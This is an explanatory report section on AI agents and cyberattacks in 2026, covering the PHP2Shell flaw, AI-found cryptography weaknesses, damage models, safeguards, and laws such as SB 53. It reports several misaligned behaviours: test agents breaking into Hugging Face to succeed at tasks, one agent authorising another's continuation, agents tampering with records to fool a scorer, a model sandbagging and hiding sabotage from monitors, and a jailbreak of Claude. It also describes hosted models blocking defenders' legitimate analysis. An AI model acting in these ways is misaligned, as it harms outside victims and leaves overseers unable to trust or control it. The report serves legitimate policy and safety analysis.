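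As of 26 October, there was still no known successful attack on a real organisation and no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had recorded successful attacks only on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to exploit. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that an attack on a European government agency was related to the flaws.

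Whittaker gives three reasons why the feared wave of attacks had not arrived by the end of the month: the embargo largely held, the flaws were difficult to exploit, and defenders were lucky. The episode also supports the argument that variety among systems protects people. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, a security company, told SC Media UK that an exploit that works on one server may not work across many differently configured ones.

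This was a fairly favourable test for defenders, because the people who first developed the exploits wanted the flaws repaired. Attackers who had found the flaws first would have given the web hosts no time to prepare. Amazon saw some exploitation before the public release, which suggests to Whittaker that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. If they found the flaws independently, Willison's worry about embargoes is justified.

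The absence of mass exploitation in late October also doesn't show that the danger had passed. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), published on 4 November, describes an exploit that "ravages servers". On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same route, so owners who had installed the October fixes had more work to do. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking on 3 December whether the affair had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

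### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank payments, passwords and software updates almost everywhere, so a serious weakness in a common method could expose many systems at once. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

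Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards, or explained whether the findings break those standards or only weaken their mathematical assumptions. The difference matters because a cryptographic method that takes a thousand years to break instead of a million is still safe to use, but one that can be broken in an afternoon is not.

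Johnson also separates this discovery from the theoretical weaknesses that Anthropic described in two post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Those weaknesses are not serious enough for people to stop using the algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the newer discovery is unrelated to those weaknesses and does not affect the US post-quantum standards, so organisations can protect themselves by switching to those standards. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others also signed, supports a US government call to switch as soon as possible.

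Moving systems to new encryption will take time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. If two rich technology companies in a hurry need months, a small hospital with old equipment will probably need much longer. Moving also can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied, if the attacker later learns to decrypt them.

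Anthropic and OpenAI made these discoveries separately, which makes it more likely that others can do the same. Both companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Announcing that the weaknesses exist could also encourage people to search for them, as the rumour of a software bug did in Schneier's example, though a new mathematical result may be much harder to rediscover. The announcement is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses in technology that a very large number of systems depend on, but not that anyone outside the two companies can use those weaknesses. No known attack has used them.

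### How the total depends on more than ability

A simple model shows why better agents don't automatically cause more damage. Suppose that attackers choose targets at random and that owners gradually repair a flaw. The expected damage is then roughly

D = 1.44 × a × e × s × h × L,

where a is the number of attempts per day, e is the share of targets exposed at the start, and s is the chance that an attempt on an exposed target succeeds. The number of days it takes owners to repair half of the remaining exposed targets is h, and L is the average loss per break-in. The factor 1.44 comes from adding up the attempts while the number of exposed targets shrinks. The formula works only if there are many more exposed targets than break-ins.

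All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Attempts per day | Exposed at start | Chance of success | Days to repair half | Loss per break-in | Break-ins | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agents | 10,000 | 20% | 1% | 10 | $200,000 | About 290 | $58 million |
| Better agents | 100,000 | 20% | 5% | 10 | $200,000 | About 14,400 | $2.9 billion |
| Better agents, better defence | 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 1 | $200,000 | About 720 | $144 million |
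| Costly targets, slow repair | 100 | 50% | 5% | 200 | $10 million | About 720 | $7.2 billion |

The better agents make ten times as many attempts and are five times as likely to succeed, so the damage rises fiftyfold if nothing else changes. But if half as many targets are exposed and owners repair them ten times as fast, the damage is only 2.5 times what the weaker agents caused. In the last case, a hundred attempts a day do more damage than a hundred thousand, because the targets are expensive and take months to repair.

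AI capability affects almost every number in the formula. Agents that discover new flaws increase the share of exposed targets, and agents that write fixes can reduce both that share and the time it takes to repair the rest. Attackers can also use agents to pick the victims with the most to lose. In the PHP2Shell case, there were millions of attempts, but the chance of success appears to have been close to zero in the first week, which kept the damage from break-ins low.

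The model leaves out several things that could make the total much larger. It treats break-ins as independent, although one shared technique could make thousands succeed together. It also omits the customers of a hacked supplier and services that their owners shut down as a precaution. Most of these numbers have no good public estimates. Researchers can count attempts with decoy servers, but they know much less about how many attacks succeed on real systems or what the victims and the people who depend on them lose.

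## The argument for safeguards whoever starts the attack

The formula for expected damage doesn't include who started the attack. If a hospital loses its computers for a week, its patients wait just as long whether a criminal ordered the attack or an agent broke in to finish a harmless task. Some researchers conclude that people who build, use or defend against AI agents need safeguards whether or not a malicious person is involved.

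### The argument and who holds it

No single source sets out the whole argument. This version is a reconstruction from several sources that each defend a part of it:

1. The damage an attack does depends on what the attacking system can do and what it can reach, not on whose idea the attack was.
2. Defenders often can't identify the initiator in time to stop the attack.
3. Ordered and unordered attacks shade into each other, so safeguards designed for only one kind will miss cases in between.
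4. Some safeguards work whoever initiated the attack.
5. Therefore, the absence of a malicious person is no reason to omit those safeguards, and the presence of one is no reason to rely on punishment alone.

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity* reports that in May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned that autonomous systems become more dangerous when they are connected to sensitive infrastructure, outside tools and internal permissions. In their work on detecting attacks by agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders are poorly equipped to tell who is behind such an attack.

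The claims that the boundary between misuse and misalignment is blurred, and that the two can share safeguards, come mainly from Ngo (2024), *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. He argues that once AIs are agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself, so misuse will look much like misalignment "except for the very first bit".

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* comes closest to arguing for safeguards whoever starts the attack. It calls cyber operations by agents a reality "whether or not intended by their operators". For operations on behalf of the US government, it recommends both technical controls and stronger penalties for companies that break the rules.

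The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the four premises, because a safeguard can work in every case and still cost more than it saves. The argument therefore needs an assumption about cost. A safeguard is worth having if

r₁ × H₁ + r₂ × H₂ > C,

where H₁ and H₂ are the yearly harm to expect from ordered and unordered attacks without it, r₁ and r₂ are the shares of that harm it would prevent, and C is its yearly cost, including any inconvenience.

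Suppose that attacks people order AI agents to carry out would cost $3 million a year, and attacks agents start on their own would cost $1.5 million. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would prevent half the harm from each, saving $1.5 million on the first kind and $750,000 on the second. A manager who considered only one kind of attack would reject the safeguard, even though the combined saving of $2.25 million is more than it costs. These numbers are invented, but any organisation in which different teams assess misuse and misalignment could realistically make this mistake.

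### Ability, reach and intent

An AI system with wide access can cause harm that nobody intends. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a bug had caused its workplace assistant, 365 Copilot Chat, to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite settings meant to prevent this. Csernatoni and Pawlak, who describe the case, stress that nobody had told the assistant to process confidential material. It already had access to the mailboxes, and a coding error let it bypass the settings.

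Supporters of these safeguards also cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent's combined ability to read private information, take in material from the open internet and send messages to outsiders. Someone can make such an agent leak data by planting an instruction on a web page, and the agent could also leak data by mistake while doing its assigned job. Removing any one of the three abilities makes both kinds of leak less likely, without anyone having to predict whose instruction the agent would have followed.

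But intent affects damage too, because it shapes how an attacker uses its abilities. Someone who wants a ransom or a blackout will choose targets with a higher loss per break-in. The attack on Hugging Face could have been much worse with a different aim, since a saboteur would probably have used the server key that one agent left unused.

Intent also affects persistence, but malicious attackers are not always more persistent. A spy may work on one important target for years, while an extortionist usually moves on when a victim becomes more trouble than the ransom is worth. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget may have no such reason to stop, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

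The premise is therefore too strong as stated. Ability and reach set an upper limit on the damage, and the attacker's aim helps determine how close the damage comes to that limit. The limit is the better guide for someone deciding how much access to give an agent, because they can control the access but can't foresee every aim the agent might serve. The likely aims of attackers matter a great deal, however, when a government is deciding which services to protect first.

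### Identifying the initiator in time

Hugging Face had to respond to the July attack without knowing who was behind it (Fortune, 2026). Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion but that the company did not know which model powered it. The company considered that it might be a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Neither was right, because the agents were running on models that OpenAI was testing.

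By then, Hugging Face had closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the stolen credentials, all without needing to know whether a person had ordered the attack.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six basic questions that are hard to answer with current detection methods. The questions include whether an agent or a human is directing the activity, whether an agent is staying within its authorised limits, and under whose authority it is acting. As one remedy, they propose an agent identifier, a lasting, verifiable digital credential that an agent would present when dealing with critical infrastructure.

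An identifier could help a hospital find the company responsible for a misbehaving agent much sooner. It would not show whether anyone at that company had ordered the misbehaviour, and criminals have good reason to avoid using an identifier or to steal someone else's. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore combine identifiers with tools that monitor what an agent does inside a network, whatever identifier it presents.

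Operators who want to avoid blame also have a reason to direct their agents less. According to the research that described HACCAs, a person can help such an agent by setting up its computers or restoring it after a shutdown, but each intervention makes the attack easier to trace to that person. Attacks that someone ordered may therefore come to look more like attacks that no one ordered.

The premise is weaker for companies that run the models. Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and requests in the 2025 espionage campaign. But a company may have the necessary records and still fail to make the connection, as OpenAI failed to in July.

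Finding out who operates an agent is usually more urgent than finding out who initiated the attack, because the operator may be able to switch the agent off. An innocent operator will probably do so when asked. The question of who initiated the attack soon comes up again because a guilty operator will refuse, but the victim can disconnect its machines before that question is answered.

OpenAI now has a rule for its own agents that fits this reasoning. When its monitoring produces one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They do not have to work out why the agent acted that way before pausing it.

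### Tool and threat actor

The researchers who described HACCAs treat them as both a new kind of tool and a new kind of threat actor. A system is a tool while its operator can direct, change and stop it. It becomes a threat actor if the operator permanently loses that ability, even if its skills, access and goal stay the same.

They give three ways this could happen. The agent's aims could diverge from its operator's, as when an agent built to disrupt a foreign military network spreads to civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. An enemy could take over the agent's command channel and turn it against its operator. Or several agents could interfere with one another and cause outages. In each case, an operation that someone ordered causes damage they did not want.

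The same researchers think this would be unlikely with early HACCAs, because an escaped agent would have to sustain itself and resist attempts to shut it down. But agents can do damage without being able to survive on their own, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Lawful operations could also get out of control. Just Security discusses a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 that creates a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government supervision. The memorandum does not rule out the use of agents. Even if everyone giving orders had a legitimate purpose, the agents could hit the wrong target or do more damage than expected. Just Security therefore argues that operators should be able to constrain the agents or shut them down, and that the programme should accept only targets for which the benefit clearly outweighs these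 risks.

What counts as an order becomes less clear when agents take instructions from one another. During the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, one agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, though no person had given the order and the other agent had no authority to give it.

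Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the term "misaligned coalitions", meaning groups of humans and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. He argues that people working on safety rarely need to know who is in charge of such a group. The term fits a criminal gang whose agents do most of the planning, but it fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents' main purpose there was to do well on a test.

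The distinction between attacks that a person ordered and attacks that no one ordered can also be useful even if some cases are unclear. A person clearly ordered the 2025 espionage campaign, and no one ordered the attack on Hugging Face. The unclear cases are still a good reason to build safeguards that work when it's uncertain whether anyone ordered the attack.

Ngo himself gives a strong example of how a safeguard that works against one kind of attacker can be useless against another. If terrorists are the main danger from biological weapons, restricting open-weight models seems sensible. If governments are the main danger, he argues, the conclusion might reverse, because governments will have powerful AI anyway and open models could help everyone else defend themselves. His example is about who the attacker is, not whether there is one, but it also applies to cyberattacks.

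### Safeguards that work in every case

Ngo argues that misuse and misalignment call for shared safeguards because they pose similar technical problems. A company needs much of the same equipment to record and review what happens, whether it is monitoring users for misuse or models for misalignment. Similarly, a misaligned model may behave well until some circumstance changes its behaviour, and someone who wants to misuse a model may plant a hidden trigger in it. In both cases, testers have to find the rare input that makes the model act very differently.

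Google DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, treats misuse and misalignment separately but includes some of the same measures for both. According to the summary *Risk Areas*, the plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first tries to produce an aligned model, and the second limits the harm if that fails. The second includes monitoring and access control, which the plan also uses against misuse. This overlap is good evidence for the premise, because Shah and colleagues were not trying to remove the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

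Defenders can also detect an intruder inside a network without knowing who sent it or why. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. As a simple illustration, suppose an intruder has to take 20 steps and defenders have a 5 per cent chance of catching it at each one. It will complete all 20 unnoticed 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If the defenders raise their chance to 10 per cent per step, the intruder's chance falls to 12 per cent (0.90²⁰). This assumes that the steps are independent, but an agent that can avoid one alarm may be able to avoid others like it.

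The effect of other safeguards depends much more on who starts the attack. Identity checks can keep out known criminals or make them easier to find, but the engineers who ran the July tests would have passed any check. Threats of punishment deter people who expect to be caught, but can influence an agent only indirectly, by making its developer or operator more careful.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests has a different weakness, because it relies on the model to apply the training. A criminal may talk the model out of refusing, as the espionage group did with Claude. If no one ordered the attack, there may be no harmful request to refuse, and a misaligned model may not apply its training to its own plans. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude from the espionage case that defenders can't depend on models to regulate themselves. Organisations that use agents therefore need their own limits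 on what an agent may do while it is running, and a way to suspend it.

Better alignment could help criminals, because a powerful AI system may be faithfully aligned with a malicious person. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal problem". It recommends preventing such people from developing very capable systems and from removing the safeguards on existing ones, along with criminal penalties and efforts to make society less vulnerable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and especially good governance essential to reducing the risk of catastrophic misuse.

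It would be a mistake to rely on containment and neglect agents' motives. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle". She says agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations, they will try their hardest to find holes in the security. She wants AI companies, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards so that models no longer want to cheat on tests.

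Cotra's is the best objection to treating all attacks alike. A sandbox that holds today's agent may fail against next year's, so a developer who ignores the cause of the behaviour has to improve the sandbox at least as fast as the agents improve. Alignment training, if it works, removes the agent's reason to escape. But developers can't yet verify that it has worked, and it does nothing about criminals who run their own model. Developers need both containment and alignment training, and Cotra objects to relying on containment alone.

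The argument also leaves open how strict a shared safeguard should be. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, and could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but recommended that defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

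In this case, a safeguard that ignored who was asking hindered the victim. An identity check could have helped by letting verified defenders submit material that the provider blocks for everyone else. A provider can therefore err by knowing too little about its users as well as by trusting that information too much. The initiator's identity barely matters for some safeguards, such as disconnecting a machine that is leaking data, but it is most of the evidence a provider has when deciding who may analyse malicious code with a powerful model.

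### One hospital group, four attacks

Suppose eight hospitals share one computer system for patient records and appointments, and an attack puts it out of action for five days. The damage is the same in each of these invented versions:

- **Advised attack:** A criminal asks a model to explain published software flaws and help with some code. He then breaks in himself, encrypts the records and demands a ransom.
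- **Delegated attack:** The criminal tells a group of agents to extort money from the hospitals. They do the rest while he sleeps.
- **Attack as a means:** An analyst at an insurance company asks an agent for a report on waiting times. The hospitals haven't published the figures, so the agent breaks into the records system to get them and damages the database.
- **Attack without a task:** Agents that someone left running after a project look for more computing power. They take over the hospitals' servers to run copies of themselves, and the records system stops working.

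On the first day, the hospitals need the same things in all four versions. Someone has to notice the problem and disconnect the affected machines. Staff need paper procedures they have practised, and technicians need recent backups the attacker could not reach.

The differences matter when the hospitals try to end the attack. The criminal may give them a way to recover the records if they pay him, though they have no guarantee that he will. The analyst may be able to stop her agent at once if somebody traces it to her company and it still obeys her. In the last version there is nobody to pay or persuade, so the owners of the computers have to find and remove every copy.

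The safeguards that could have prevented the attack differ even more. In this table, access limits restrict the accounts, data and tools an agent can use, and isolation keeps the agent in a sandbox. The company that provides the model does the monitoring. The ratings are rough judgements of how much each safeguard would help.

| Safeguard | Advised attack | Delegated attack | Attack as a means | Attack without a task |
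|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Little | Little, if the criminal sets them | A lot | A lot, while they hold |
| Isolation | Little | Little, if the criminal runs the agents | A lot | A lot, while it holds |
| Monitoring | Some | A lot, if a provider hosts the model | A lot, if a provider hosts the model | A lot, if a provider hosts the model |
| Identity checks | Some | Some | Little | Little |
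| Alignment training | Some, through refusals | Some, through refusals | A lot, if it works | A lot, if it works |
| Hardened targets | A lot | A lot | A lot | A lot |
| Incident response | A lot | A lot | A lot | A lot |

Access limits and isolation are the clearest examples of safeguards that depend on the initiator. The insurance company could have given its agent access only to published statistics. The criminal wants his agents to reach the hospitals, so he will not put them in a sandbox, but a provider hosting them could restrict them without his agreement.

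Monitoring is useful against a wider range of attacks. In the advised attack, the provider sees only questions and pieces of code, many of which could come from a student or a security professional. In the other three attacks, it can see what the agents do over many steps. But none of this helps if the criminal or the runaway agents use an open-weight model that no provider hosts.

Only hardened targets and incident response help a lot in every version. The hospitals control both safeguards, so they work whichever model the attacker uses and wherever it runs. This narrows the premise that some safeguards work in every case, because the ones that come closest to doing so are mostly at the victim's end.

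This is a practical problem for the argument, because many potential victims are poorly equipped to protect themselves. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect hospitals, utilities, municipalities and small operators of critical infrastructure to be among the weakest targets for agents. These organisations often have fewer technical resources, less spare capacity and weaker incident response than large companies or governments. Csernatoni and Pawlak want them to get targeted support, not only binding rules. Without that support, the most general safeguards would also be the ones that organisations are least able to put in place.

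The other safeguards can reduce the number of attacks that hospitals' existing defences have to withstand, for example if the insurance company's limits stop its agent and the provider's monitoring catches half of the criminals. A developer can usually afford these measures much more easily than a hospital can, and one improvement by the developer can protect thousands of potential victims.

### Prevention and blame

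Who started the attack matters much more after it is over. In the two versions where the criminal ordered the attack, he meant to harm the hospitals. Using agents doesn't make him less guilty, just as someone who hires an arsonist is still responsible for the fire. The analyst asked for a report and probably deserves no punishment. Her employer may have to pay for some of the damage if it gave the agent too much access or ignored earlier problems. In the version without a task, investigators would have to establish who left the agents running and what that person could have foreseen.

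Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, writes in *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that "the AI acted on its own" is technically true of the Hugging Face attack but irrelevant to responsibility. He compares this excuse to a bank blaming its fraud-detection program for freezing every customer's account. He argues that a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with reduced constraints and fails to contain it is accountable for all three decisions.

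Failing to contain a system isn't a decision in the same sense as building or testing it. A company that took every reasonable precaution also deserves less blame than one that ignored several warnings, even if their agents do the same damage. But Werner is right that an agent's autonomy doesn't by itself excuse the people who deployed it. If it did, companies could reduce their responsibility by supervising their agents less.

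The labels "accident" and "misuse" can also distort blame. The forum post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when people may have ignored an obvious risk, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to cause it. The post is about AI risks to the whole world, which it argues people will accept for personal benefit without wanting the disaster. An attack on hospitals that nobody ordered could happen in a similar way, after several people ignored a warning because it was convenient.

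Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that a state remains legally responsible for the cyber operations it deploys, even though its responsibility is harder to prove when an agent chooses its own targets or escalates an operation. An operator who gives a HACCA fewer instructions leaves less evidence. A rule that held operators responsible only for what they specifically ordered would reward them for losing control of the agent.

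Blame therefore contributes to prevention but can't replace it. A court can fine a company that neglected its safeguards, which may lead other companies to take their own more seriously. It can do much less about a foreign intelligence service or a criminal nobody can identify. Even a successful prosecution comes too late for a patient who needed an operation during the attack.

Blame can also make prevention harder if companies hide incidents to avoid it. Aviation deals with this problem through international rules under which accident investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and courts handle liability separately. Similar investigations of attacks by agents could look for failures in the safeguards before anyone had settled who was at fault.

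Both kinds of inquiry need reliable records. Just Security recommends detailed logs that nobody can alter, because they help operators review and repair a failure promptly and provide a basis for accountability. Such logs would be especially valuable after attacks by agents, because agents can tamper with records of their own actions, as some did in July. Logs can show which instructions people gave and what the agents did, though not always why the agents did it. Responders can usually start repairs without knowing why, and courts can often judge the people involved without knowing it either.

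### The strongest version

A narrower version of the argument still holds after the objections. People who run capable agents, and people who run services that many others depend on, should have safeguards that limit an attack before anyone knows who started it. They should weigh the total harm each safeguard would prevent, whether or not someone ordered the attack, against its expense and other drawbacks, including any legitimate work by defenders that it blocks. They should also keep the safeguards that depend on who starts the attack, with identity checks and punishment for malicious people and careless operators, and alignment training for models that might attack without an order.

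This version allows for intent to affect damage and for ordered and unordered attacks to differ often. It requires only that both kinds are likely enough to be worth preparing for, and that people can't reliably tell beforehand which kind they will face. Someone who thought unordered attacks would always be trivial could still reject part of it. They would want hospitals to harden their systems against criminals but see little need for an AI company to restrict agents that only its own trusted staff can use.

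The argument therefore makes little difference to a bank, which needs strong defences against criminals anyway. It matters most inside AI companies and research institutes, where staff may switch off safeguards for a test because nobody involved means any harm. The attacks of July 2026 began in such tests.

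## How companies and laws apply the argument

California's legislature accepted part of the argument in 2025, when it passed SB 53. The bill's findings list "malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also put its own agents under some of the controls it had built for customers. Criminal law has changed much less and still requires a person or company with a guilty state of mind.

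### Conduct without human oversight

Under SB 53, a risk can count as catastrophic if the possible harm exceeds the law's thresholds for casualties or money and involves one of three kinds of behaviour by a model. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amended the state's RAISE Act, uses the same wording.

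The clause on oversight works better for attacks that no person ordered. It applies if an analyst's unsupervised agent breaks into a group of hospitals to find figures for a report, but not if a criminal takes a model's advice and then breaks into the same hospitals himself. However many patients die in the second case, the clause doesn't apply because the model didn't carry out the attack.

Delegated attacks are harder to classify under these laws. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved the break-ins and decided which data to take, which was arguably meaningful oversight even though those people were spies. Neither law specifies whose oversight counts. Read literally, the clause covers a criminal who leaves his agents unsupervised but not one who carefully checks their work, though a court might decide that the legislators had a responsible user in mind.

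New York's original act also covered autonomous conduct, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But its liability standard was narrower, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That standard could have excused developers from liability for many attacks that no one ordered. For example, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is nearly the opposite of a probable consequence.

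Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Developers must also send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. These duties are the most relevant to attacks that no one ordered, because they apply before a model has any customers. The public transparency report is due only when a company deploys a model, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so it would never have had to publish a report on that model.

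California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. Neither deadline depends on whether a person ordered the attack, but the definition of an incident is narrow. The July attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and no public estimate of its cost is close to $1 billion. The one remaining category covers a model that, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

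Some of the July agents tampered with records, apparently to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that this isn't deceiving the developer, and a regulator could reply that fooling the developer's scorer amounts to the same thing. So it is unclear whether either law would require a company to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### The European code's two categories

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding. Signatories must assess four risks, including cyber offence and loss of control. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious actors or by automating the discovery of flaws. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably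 direct, modify or shut down a model.

An attack that nobody ordered can fall between these two categories. The July attack had no malicious actor, and OpenAI could still shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing. A team assessing cyber offence might consider only what a criminal could do with the model, while a team assessing loss of control might consider only whether people could still switch it off. The code's wording is broad enough to cover the July attack, but each team could assume that the other was assessing that kind of attack.

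The code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. Covering breaches that hurt nobody makes the code better than the state laws' definition, because a break-in can be a serious warning long before one causes a death.

The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The research model behind most of the July attack might have qualified for this exception until it broke into another company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, was already available to customers.

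### Criminal intent and civil liability

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only to people who intentionally gain access without authorisation or intentionally cause damage. Robert Morris, who released the 1988 worm, was the first person a jury convicted under the act. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but an appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he had intended the unauthorised access.

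When an agent attacks without being told to, no person intended even the access. American law can hold a company guilty of a crime, but normally because of what its employees or other human representatives did and knew. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, recklessness about damage is enough in some cases, but the accused must still have known that the act was unauthorised. The agent itself can't be a defendant, so an attack that would send a human hacker to prison may leave no one criminally liable.

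Under civil law, victims can sue a careless company for negligence. They must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable damage, but not that anyone intended the harm. After July 2026, a developer that tests agents without monitoring will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack on outsiders. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the negligence claim.

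Many victims of a large attack would still get nothing. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by negligence, so an injured hospital patient would have a much better claim than a clinic that went unpaid because a billing company was offline. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of negligence. But it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

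### One model, two kinds of customer

Since limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic has offered its most capable models as two products, Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

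This arrangement works mainly against attacks that a person orders, because it depends on who is asking. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's misuse report, which covered the period up to August and found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable had been available for only about two months by then.

Tiered access protects much less against attacks that nobody ordered. Mythos 5 attacked real people during tests by AISI, which is the kind of user tiered access is meant to trust, so stricter identity checks would not have helped.

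OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". To prevent misuse by customers, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. To catch misalignment, OpenAI monitors Astra's behaviour whenever a customer's agent uses tools. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff could use it, and OpenAI monitors everything it does inside the company, including its written reasoning.

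OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulated hacking tests, Astra tried to attack outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI tested what agents do after repeatedly failing at a hacking challenge. AISI's conditions were closer to those of July, although Astra usually recognised that they weren't real.

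A more serious weakness is that Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that Astra can control its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI points out that it had told Astra to do this and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. But OpenAI's calculation that monitoring would have caught the July agents early is based on agents that wrote openly about what they were doing, and monitoring might work less well on agents that don't.

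### Changes to OpenAI's internal tests

According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI at first saw the July attack primarily as a security issue, but later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven the intrusion. So its response covers both the computers that agents run on and how it trains the agents.

On 7 August, after deciding it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is hard to say how much of the response was due to the attack, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework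 had already committed it to a pause at the Critical level. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

OpenAI's technical report sets out the main changes for its own agents:

- **Isolation:** Risky code must run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. Technical controls prevent these agents from reaching the internet directly or through another service.
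- **Monitoring:** OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Before July, it had monitored most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the attack.
- **Stopping:** OpenAI is developing tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and a way to end tests automatically if staff don't answer an alert.
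- **Training:** Agents get rewards for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

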